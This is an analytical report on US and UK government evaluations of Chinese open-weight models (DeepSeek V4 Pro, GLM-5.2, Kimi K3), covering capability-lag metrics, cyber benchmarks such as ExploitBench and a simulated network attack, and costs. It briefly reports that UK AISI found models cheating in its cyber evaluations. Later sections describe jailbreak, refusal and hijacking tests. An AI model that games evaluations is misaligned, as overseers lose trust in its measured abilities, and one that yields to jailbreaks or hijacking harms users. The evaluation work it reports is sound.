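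CAISI's scaffold might also have lowered V4 Pro's scores. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings, but it checked for hosting errors with GPQA-Diamond, a set of self-contained science questions. That check would catch a badly loaded model but not a scaffold that suited V4 Pro poorly. But a poor scaffold can't explain the whole pattern, because V4 Pro also trails on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle-solving benchmark.

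### What the single score assumes

The formula gives each model a single ability score. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher than V4 Pro, so it should do better on every benchmark, apart from chance results. But V4 Pro beat it on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. Some of those leads are only a point or two and could be luck, but the contrast with the results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 is too large to be luck. V4 Pro is close to the frontier in mathematics and far behind it in some other areas. A single score averages out these differences, but a foreign ministry worried about code-breaking would want to know how well the model does at mathematics.

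CAISI gives each of the five domains a fifth of the total weight, divided equally among its benchmarks. Cyber and abstract reasoning each have a single benchmark here, so each of those counts three times as much as any one mathematics test. The three benchmarks on which V4 Pro is weakest make up a third of the list but carry half the weight. By a rough calculation from the raw percentages, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by about 5 percentage points when every benchmark has equal weight, and by about 8 when every domain does. CAISI's choice is reasonable, because if every benchmark had equal weight, adding two more mathematics contests would make China look stronger, but it is still a convention with no basis in the data.

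Another weakness of the cyber score is that the 32 per cent is partly a prediction. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and used the IRT model to estimate the rest. The prediction is sound if the challenges that are hard for other models are also hard for V4 Pro. If V4 Pro's strengths are unusual, as the mathematics results suggest, the missing results could be better or worse than estimated. The cyber score carries a fifth of the weight, and CAISI does not report in its write-up how many of the challenges it ran.

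CAISI also gave every model the same scaffold and the same token limit on each benchmark. The limit was a weighted count of one million tokens per task for PortBench and the hacking challenges, and half that for SWE-bench Verified. Equal limits make the models easier to compare, but they penalise a model that needs more tokens to reach an answer, even if each token costs its user less. A state that cared about one important target would pay for far more tokens than CAISI allowed.

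V4 Pro did better on cost. CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability and price, found only GPT-5.4 mini (749 points), and compared the cost of running each model on tasks that both solved. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input but about a fifth as much for input already stored on its servers, which matters for agents because they constantly reread the same text. In its September 2025 comparison, CAISI had found the American model cheaper.

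### Other measures of the gap

The Decoder doubted most of this in *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI's chart shows American models pulling away, whereas the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, showed a fairly steady gap at the time. The Decoder suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. CAISI does have a motive, but it would be odd for it to exaggerate the lag in a report where it also praised DeepSeek's prices. Several measures of the lag from outside government are also close to eight months.

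The longest series comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also uses item response theory, but estimates a difficulty for each benchmark instead of each task. It also estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability, so benchmarks that separate similar models well have more influence. For every day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and calculates how long ago the best American score was last that low, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

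Epoch AI later compared open-weight with closed models, which is nearly the same as comparing Chinese with American ones, because most leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier is closed. From January to May 2026, it put the open models an average of four months and 8 index points behind. The scores are imprecise. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, one of the best Chinese models of that spring, 151.6 points, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. The top of that range reaches the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, then one of the strongest American models. Much of the uncertainty probably affects all the scores together and so matters less for the gap, but Epoch's ranges still give reason to doubt a margin of two weeks.

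CAISI's own figure for the lag also fell, to about six months. In its next overall assessment, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, performed about as well as an American model from December 2025. The British institute's range of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks, though NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented it as a general finding.

Kimi K3 shows how much the estimated lag depends on the index. In July, scaling01 placed it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier using Artificial Analysis's scores, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind using an early estimate of its ECI score. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of Artificial Analysis's index, so it mostly measures the skills that Moonshot had advertised. scaling01 regards that index as a guide to everyday usefulness and the ECI as a better guide to general ability. That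 seems right, although an official worried about what Chinese software companies can do this year might prefer Artificial Analysis's index.

Rankings are even less stable, since a model can fall without getting worse. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July but ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models.

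On 5 October Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the leading Chinese models 3 per cent behind their American rivals, which was both the smallest and the most quoted figure of the autumn. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, it was based on scores from LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, and the best American model, which ABC Color's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE.UU. en IA* (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 83.4. The gap had been about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. China Daily led with the 3 per cent figure and also quoted Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua University dean, who put the lag at two to three months. Neither his estimate nor the LiveBench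 scores show how Chinese models perform on hard private tests.

Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index had similarly concluded in the spring that the gap between the US and China had "effectively closed". An Anthropic model was 2.7 per cent ahead in March. A few weeks later, CAISI announced its estimate of an eight-month lag.

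By late November, opinion had reversed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and says the gap could grow to nine months. That forecast assumes that American companies prevent distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and that Chinese developers continue to struggle to rent chips abroad. Tom's Hardware also reports that the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, now scored 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Part of that gap comes from tests that Artificial Analysis had added in the meantime, on which Chinese models did slightly worse.

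In December, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, still put the lag at about six to seven months, based mostly on Epoch's work. It suggests adding two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The size of that adjustment is the writer's guess, but the direction is plausible, since all these lags are measured from release dates. The article also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models at all. That estimate is the relevant one for judging what China could build in isolation, but it is much less certain than the measured lag.

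Measured lags for broad sets of tasks in 2026 mostly fall between four and eight months, with CAISI's May figure at the upper end of that range. ChinaTalk relies on Epoch, and Epoch and CAISI use related methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

### Why percentages, points and months disagree

As models improve, a fixed benchmark becomes easier for all of them, so the gap between their scores can fall from 43 to 9 to 3 percentage points while the gap in ability stays the same. In the table above, a 460-point lead amounts to only 3 percentage points on tasks that V4 Pro solves 97 per cent of the time. CAISI found the same gap on OTIS-AIME 2025, where V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. This effect may account for some of the fall on LiveBench from 15 to 3 per cent, although Chinese models may also have gained ground.

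Expressing the gap as a percentage of an index score is worse, because such scales have no natural zero. V4 Pro's score of 800 is 37 per cent below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model's score, its predictions would not change, but V4 Pro would be only 20 per cent behind. The same problem applies to Epoch's index, on which Kimi K2.6 was about 5 per cent below GPT-5.5 Pro.

Index points and months are both sensible measures, but they depend on the speed of the leader:

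gap in points ≈ lag in months × points the leader gains per month

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Models without such reasoning have risen by only 6. A rival eight months behind a leader that gains 6 points a year trails by 4 points. If the leader speeds up to 14 points a year and the rival closes to six months, the rival trails by 7 points, so the gap in points has grown even though the lag in months has shrunk. This may partly explain The Decoder's contrast between a widening gap and a steady one. Artificial Analysis's scale may also contribute, because it stops at 100 and so compresses scores near the top.

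The formula assumes smooth progress. Suppose the best Chinese and American models are equal on Monday, and an American company releases a model 8 points better on Tuesday. By Epoch's method, the lag on Tuesday is one day, though the gap is 8 points. If nobody releases anything for the next three months, the gap stays at 8 points and the lag grows to three months. Something like this must explain why Epoch measured a gap of 8 points but a lag of only four months in early 2026, when 8 points at 14 points a year would be about seven months.

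Benchmarks also change. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and AI, describes how the open models of 2024 caught up with GPT-4o. By December, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on the firm's measure, against GPT-4o's 95.5. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September, and the gap opened again as testers moved to harder benchmarks that suited the new models. A gap close to zero on an established benchmark may therefore mean that the follower has caught up, or that the benchmark doesn't measure the leader's latest advances.

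A lag in months, measured on a broad and partly held-out set of tasks, is the least bad summary for a government that wants to infer a rival's strength, if it appears with the scores for each domain. Even then, it covers only released models.

### How large a lead is enough

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that democracies could slow AI development for safety's sake, but only by as much as American companies' lead over China allows. If he is right, they could slow down much more with an eight-month lead than with a two-month one.

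Zilan Qian, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, doubts that a better measurement would decide the matter. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people argue for stricter export controls so that the United States could get far enough ahead to slow down. When asked how far that was, none of them had a clear answer. In practice they seemed to treat a bigger lead as always better, and on that view no lead measured by CAISI or Epoch would be enough.

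Qian attributes this to other worries that people attach to the gap. Some are about what goes into AI, such as talent, electricity and data, and others are about its use, such as sales, the spread of open models and adoption across the economy. Qian thinks most of these have little bearing on frontier capability. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Famous researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at such institutions in 2025. Qian thinks people mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for capabilities, and that anxiety makes them receptive to such evidence.

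Qian may rely too much on the measured gap being steady, since it varies so much between indexes. Worries about how countries use AI are also more relevant than worries about electricity. A country could trail by seven months in its best models and still get more military or economic benefit from them, and none of the tests behind the lag would detect it. But the central argument survives both objections. A government can't tell whether eight months, or any other lead, is enough until it has said what it needs the time for, however precisely CAISI measures the lead. If it wants six months to test each new model before release, it can compare that need with the lag, preferably the forward-looking one.

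## GLM-5.2, July 2026: one model tested by US and British institutes

The US and British governments separately tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published the results on 17 July. UK AISI published its own study that month, covering GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two institutes set mostly different tasks, so agreement between their results is better evidence than the narrow margins of error that either can calculate for its own scores.

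### Setting up the model

For CAISI's 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the model's weights and ran them on their own cloud servers. CAISI chose the FP8 version, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai itself appears to serve that version to its users. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists 753 billion weights, so this version takes up roughly 750 gigabytes and the 16-bit version twice that.

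To check for errors, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a school mathematics contest. Both are sets of self-contained questions, so they would reveal badly loaded weights but not an agent scaffold that worked poorly with GLM-5.2. Z.ai had published no cyber scores, so CAISI had nothing to compare its own with.

The mathematics tests show that a small choice by the tester can affect scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that tells the model to give an explanation, then a short final answer, then its confidence in that answer. The prompt contains no mathematics, but scores were 5–10 per cent lower without it. CAISI doesn't explain why. The format may help the model reason, or it may only help the marking program find the answer.

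With the prompt, GLM-5.2 averaged 97 per cent on three mathematics contests, and the three American models in CAISI's comparison averaged between 97 and 98. Without it, GLM-5.2 would have averaged between 88 and 92 and come last, and CAISI might have reported a Chinese weakness in mathematics that did not exist. If all the problems were equally hard, a fall from 97 to 90 per cent would cut the odds of success from about 32:1 to 9:1. On the ability scale that CAISI uses to calculate lags, that is a drop of over 200 points, slightly more than the gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 in May.

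### What ExploitBench measures

For this assessment, CAISI added a cyber benchmark called *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026). It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a copy of V8 that still has it, along with the developers' later fix, so the model doesn't have to find the flaw itself. The benchmark measures how much control over the program the model can gain by using the flaw.

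Earlier benchmarks mostly recorded a pass or a fail, and many counted a crash as a pass. Lee and Brumley instead use a program that awards up to 16 "capability flags" for each flaw, in five tiers. The lowest tier is for making V8 run the faulty lines, the next is for triggering the fault, and the highest is for making V8 run code of the attacker's choosing. For the two lowest tiers, the program checks whether the faulty lines ran and whether the model's code behaves differently on the faulty and corrected versions of V8. For the three highest, it uses secret values that change each round, so a model gets no credit for claiming success, and an attack copied from a published write-up will usually fail if it contains fixed values.

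When Lee and Brumley ran the benchmark in the spring, nearly every model reached the faulty code. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.1, got as far as the middle tier on three of the 41 flaws. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, reached the top tier on 18.

Even a perfect score would leave much of an attack untested. Lee and Brumley do not grade whether an exploit would work when the attacker doesn't know the target's software version, or whether it would get past security software. They warn against reading the scores as attack success rates.

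### CAISI's scores and its two lags

CAISI's main results are below. The ExploitBench figure is the percentage of all available flags that the model captured.

| Domain and benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: ExploitBench | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Cyber: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Software: PortBench | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
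| Software: SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Science: FrontierScience | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. It used item response theory, as it had for V4 Pro, and found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. In cyber work alone, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The lag is therefore about six months overall and about four in cyber work.

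It seems odd that the lag is shorter in cyber, where GLM-5.2 is so far behind. ExploitBench scores understate the gap. Two of the 16 flags are for reaching the faulty code, which Lee and Brumley regard as mostly a matter of reading the fix. A model that does only that scores 12.5 per cent. GLM-5.2 scores about 9 points above that and Mythos Preview about 45, five times as many.

This is because American models improved at cyber tasks very quickly in the spring. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the American models of February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April, were far better than any earlier model. An official who wants to know whether GLM-5.2 can do what Mythos Preview can do should compare their scores and ignore the four-month lag.

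The overall lag was eight months when CAISI assessed V4 Pro in May. The fall to six is an imperfect measure of Chinese progress because the benchmarks changed. The 15 that CAISI lists for July leave out ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro had done badly, and include ExploitBench, which is new. The first change probably shortened the measured lag and the second probably lengthened it, but CAISI doesn't report the effect of either. V4 Pro matched an American model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 matched one from December, but the raw scores show little sign of a four-month gap. GLM-5.2 beat V4 Pro by about seven points on the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, and the two were within about two points of each other on the other seven benchmarks they shared.

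Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and The Decoder reported at the launch that it trailed Anthropic's Opus models by only a few percentage points on coding jobs lasting hours. But CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, its private benchmark for rewriting programs. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored only about four points below the score CAISI had given Opus 4.6 in May. Either contamination of the public benchmark or a real weakness at rewriting whole programs could explain this pattern.

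Some of the press went further than Z.ai. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI company Z.ai targets Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* said that GLM-5.2 "matches" Anthropic's Mythos class of models at cyber tasks. Its main evidence was a test by the security company Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 28. But Semgrep tested for a single type of flaw, in which an application exposes an internal identifier such as a user's ID, and the newspaper's list of the models tested doesn't include Mythos. The older Opus 4.6 also beat Opus 4.8, so the test is a poor guide to general cyber ability. GLM-5.2 may well be very good at finding this type of flaw, but CAISI's results rule out a general match with Mythos Preview.

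Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that Graphistry, another security company, suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and neither institute's tests provide evidence for or against the claim. If the claim is true, the scores still show what anyone with GLM-5.2 can do, but they overstate what Z.ai could have built without learning from American models.

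### The British results

Britain's institute, UK AISI, had tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. The institute gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and breaking weak encryption. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job and little security knowledge, while the eight hardest require an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

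GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, which puts it four months behind. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. When UK AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 20 times the token limit, each Chinese model still matched the same American model.

Both institutes found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyber work. Their results are not wholly independent, because CAISI ran its agents with Inspect, testing software from UK AISI, and any fault in Inspect could affect both sets of results. But UK AISI used its own tasks and CAISI took its tasks from American universities, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the agreement.

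UK AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier, in November 2025. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when new.

Based on these results, UK AISI announced that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months. This range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4 Pro's lag on the long attack, which must be more than seven months. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but those evaluations were internal, so outsiders can't check how closely the two sets of tests correspond.

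UK AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders, who can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities with no safeguards. But UK AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. According to Axios, Z.ai's founder Jie Tang said his company would probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year.

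The Chinese models were also cheaper. Using the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Models compared | Closed model, cost per task | Open-weight model, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

A full run on the cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. UK AISI did not buy its computing from the Chinese developers, so its real costs may have differed. At these prices an attacker could make about 45 attempts at a task with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although the extra attempts would not help at a step where V4 Pro always gets stuck.

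### Why short tasks and long operations give different lags

A long attack magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose an attack has *n* steps, each depends on the one before, and a model completes any step with probability *p*. Its chance of finishing is

*p*^*n*

A model that completes each step 98 per cent of the time will finish a 32-step task about 52 per cent of the time, while a model that completes each step 95 per cent of the time will finish about 19 per cent of the time. If each step were a separate task, the models would score 98 and 95 per cent, a difference too small to measure reliably with 70 tasks.

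Real attacks are less regular than this, because an agent can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled, which looks more like one hard obstacle than a steady accumulation of mistakes. UK AISI says its results can't show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and act over a long period.

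A separate test by the security company Irregular suggests that GLM-5.2 is weak at planning. Irregular ran its own copy of the model on three sets of tasks and reported the results in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). On short tasks, the model showed about as much technical depth as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those three models did better on scenarios that required a chain of dependent stages. GLM-5.2 solved none of these, often completing the early stages and then failing to build on them. Irregular concluded that the main gap was in sustaining a long operation.

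Better software around the model might make up for part of that weakness. Lee and Brumley had argued that a larger budget would not take weak models much further on ExploitBench, because many of them stopped well before the limit of 300 turns. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) kept two other Chinese open-weight models working for up to 2,000 turns and changed how the models summarised their earlier work. In tests on 21 of the 41 flaws, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the electronics company Xiaomi, captured 67 per cent of the flags over three runs, up from 32 per cent when it was free to stop early.

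Part of the problem was that the models gave up too early. They often wrote in their summaries that something was impossible. When DeepSeek's model did this, it stopped again after 66 turns on average, compared with 116 when it did not. Kang and colleagues point out that this is only an association, since a model that is truly stuck will also write that it is stuck. Lee and Brumley were partly right, because both models gained less on the 20 harder flaws, and most of the gains came early in the extra time.

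CAISI prompted the models it tested to continue when they stopped, but limited them to 300 messages. GLM-5.2's 21 per cent is therefore a minimum, and a determined government would probably get better results from it. American models might gain as much from longer runs, so these wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap. But an attacker only needs a model good enough for the target, regardless of how it ranks against others.

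The difference between the two British lags, four months and seven months, is also less meaningful than it looks. UK AISI ran fewer ranges than narrow tasks and treats the range results as weaker evidence. It also measures lags by matching models, and the matches behind these two figures are consecutive Opus releases from Anthropic.

### Which safeguards were switched off

Model-level safeguards are refusals that a developer trains into a model's weights. System-level safeguards are separate software around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards disabled. GLM-5.2 has no system-level safeguards when someone runs it on their own machines. CAISI left every model's trained-in refusals in place.

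Switching off the filters is the right way to compare what two countries' companies can build, because a filter hides a model's ability without removing it. But it is misleading for questions about misuse. The public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have their filters on, so a criminal might get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a stronger American model. Outside testers also need the companies' cooperation to repeat CAISI's tests of the American models, while anyone with enough chips can repeat its tests of GLM-5.2.

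Leaving in the refusals could have lowered scores, but it probably had little effect on the Chinese models' cyber scores. In a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused. UK AISI reports that V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but that repeating the attempt was enough. If the American models refused more often, their scores understate their ability and the true gap is wider than CAISI measured. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result, which would make the true gap narrower. Neither institute's figures show which effect is larger.

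### Refusals and hijacking

For its safeguard tests, CAISI switched the American models' filters back on to match what the public gets. It sent the models 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyber attacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, and publicly known jailbreaks made little difference. But it did work on the ExploitBench tasks, which shows that its refusals depend heavily on how a request is presented.

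This may explain why another tester got a starker result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks it was given.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct, so the results don't show whether GLM-5.2 knows more or less biology than the other models.

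As with DeepSeek's models, none of this matters much to a state that holds the weights, because it can train the model not to refuse and no company can cut off its access. CAISI describes its figures as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because it tested only misuse through prompts.

Unlike the other safeguards, resistance to hijacking protects the person using the model. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. Against attacks that CAISI's own software developed for each model, it held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. These results show that not all Chinese developers' models share the weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek's models in its 2025 hijacking tests. Of the safeguard results, this one is the most relevant to how useful the model would be to a state. For example, a ministry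 that wanted agents to read its email would have good reason to prefer GLM-5.2.

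## Kimi K3, July 2026: a joint test with limited access

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Until then, outsiders could use the model only as a hosted service. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the model had 2.8 trillion weights, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2, and that there was alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington on launch day.

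UK AISI had planned to test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. Instead, UK AISI and CAISI ran a smaller test before then. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before the weights were due, and updated it on 12 August.

### Access to the model

The institutes explain their access in a single sentence, which says they ran only a selection of their cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They don't say whose computers ran the model, whether Moonshot knew who was testing it, whether the host could read the prompts, or which tests they left out. They may have used Moonshot's public service, separate access that Moonshot gave them, or a copy hosted by another company.

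If Moonshot hosted the model, it could have seen every task the testers sent. That might explain why the assessment omits UK AISI's 70 narrow tasks and relies so much on ExploitBench, the public benchmark of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. This is a guess, as is another possible explanation, a shortage of computing power. NDTV reported that Moonshot paused new subscriptions less than two days after the launch because demand had nearly exhausted its capacity. The institutes' simulated network attack alone allowed up to a billion tokens over ten attempts.

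The type of access also affects what the institutes learned about safeguards. They report that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a network. If they used the public service, this finding covers both the refusals trained into the model and any filter Moonshot had placed around it. If they had special access, there may have been no filter to test.

The institutes don't say what they changed in August, but press reports from July allow a partial check. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gave the same ExploitBench results on 24 July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gave the same results for the network attack too. The main findings therefore did not change, so the edits were presumably to charts or wording. The updated page still describes the weights as due by 27 July,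 which had passed, and has no results from a downloaded copy.

Moonshot later released the weights under a licence that lets organisations run the model internally without special conditions. By late October, UK AISI's blog had no post on the fuller test it had planned.

### The Last Ones

The network attack took place on The Last Ones, the cyber range UK AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. The range simulates a company's network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt ends after 100 million tokens.

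TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the chain, in which the model first scans the network and breaks into web applications, then steals passwords and uses them to move between machines. Later it must reverse engineer a program, take over a server that controls other machines, tamper with the system that builds the company's software, and finally copy data out. The later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model at step 16 has done much less than half the work.

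The range is easier than a well-defended network. Nobody defends it, so a model can set off any number of alarms without penalty, and its designers made sure there was a way through.

The main results from both tests were:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones: completed attacks in 10 attempts | none reported | 1 | 6 and 7 |
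| ExploitBench: score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The figures 6 and 7 come from earlier tests of the two most reliable models. A full exploit makes V8 run code the attacker chooses.

K3's average of 17 steps over ten attempts includes one attempt that reached step 32, the last step. The other nine attempts averaged about 15 steps. K3 usually got only a few steps further than GLM-5.2.

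K3 could finish the network attack but not write a full exploit because the two tests require different skills. The machines in the range are vulnerable by design, and the difficulty is chaining together many steps. In ExploitBench, the model must take control of part of a modern browser. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access, which seems a fair reading of the two results.

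### Which American models

The institutes don't name the "leading US models", which averaged 76 per cent on ExploitBench. The best score in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, published six days earlier, was 57 per cent, so the institutes must have either tested newer models or changed the set-up. The set-up probably explains little of the difference, because GLM-5.2's score rose only from 21 to 24 per cent. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Mythos 5 on UK AISI's July chart for the range, so these two are likely candidates.

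K3 scored 44 percentage points below the unnamed models on ExploitBench, but only about nine below GPT-5.5, which came out in April. CAISI had just published the GPT-5.5 score. An official who reads that K3 is "significantly below" the frontier could easily miss how far the frontier had moved in the previous three months.

### One success in ten attempts

K3's one completed attack needs checking because, two days before the joint assessment, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The institutes don't say whether they examined the transcript. If the attack wasn't genuine, the finding would change from "sometimes" to "never observed".

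Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often K3 would succeed. Let *p* be its chance of completing the range on any one attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent. The exact 95 per cent interval runs from the lowest value of *p* at which one or more successes would still occur 2.5 per cent of the time to the highest value at which one or none would:

lower limit: 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.003

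upper limit: (1 − *p*)^10 + 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9 = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.45

K3's true success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.3 per cent to 45 per cent. At the lower limit, an attacker would need about 270 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker would need seven attempts at the observed rate of 10 per cent, and two at the upper limit. Ten successes in 100 attempts would give the same observed rate but narrow the interval to between 5 and 18 per cent.

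The comparison with the best American models is firmer than the estimate of K3's own success rate. The intervals for those models are also wide, at 26 to 88 per cent for the one with six successes in ten and 35 to 93 per cent for the one with seven. K3 and the model with six successes completed seven of 20 attempts between them. If the two were equally reliable and those seven successes were distributed at random among the 20 attempts, K3 would have had one or none only 3 per cent of the time. For the model with seven successes, the figure is 1 per cent. K3 is therefore very probably less reliable than either, but these results can't show by how much.

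These calculations account only for luck, not for the token limit, which may have held K3 back. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* said that K3 uses far more tokens than its American counterparts, so a fixed limit would put it at a disadvantage. Earlier that summer, UK AISI had found that raising the token limit changes both how capable a model appears and how fast the frontier seems to move.

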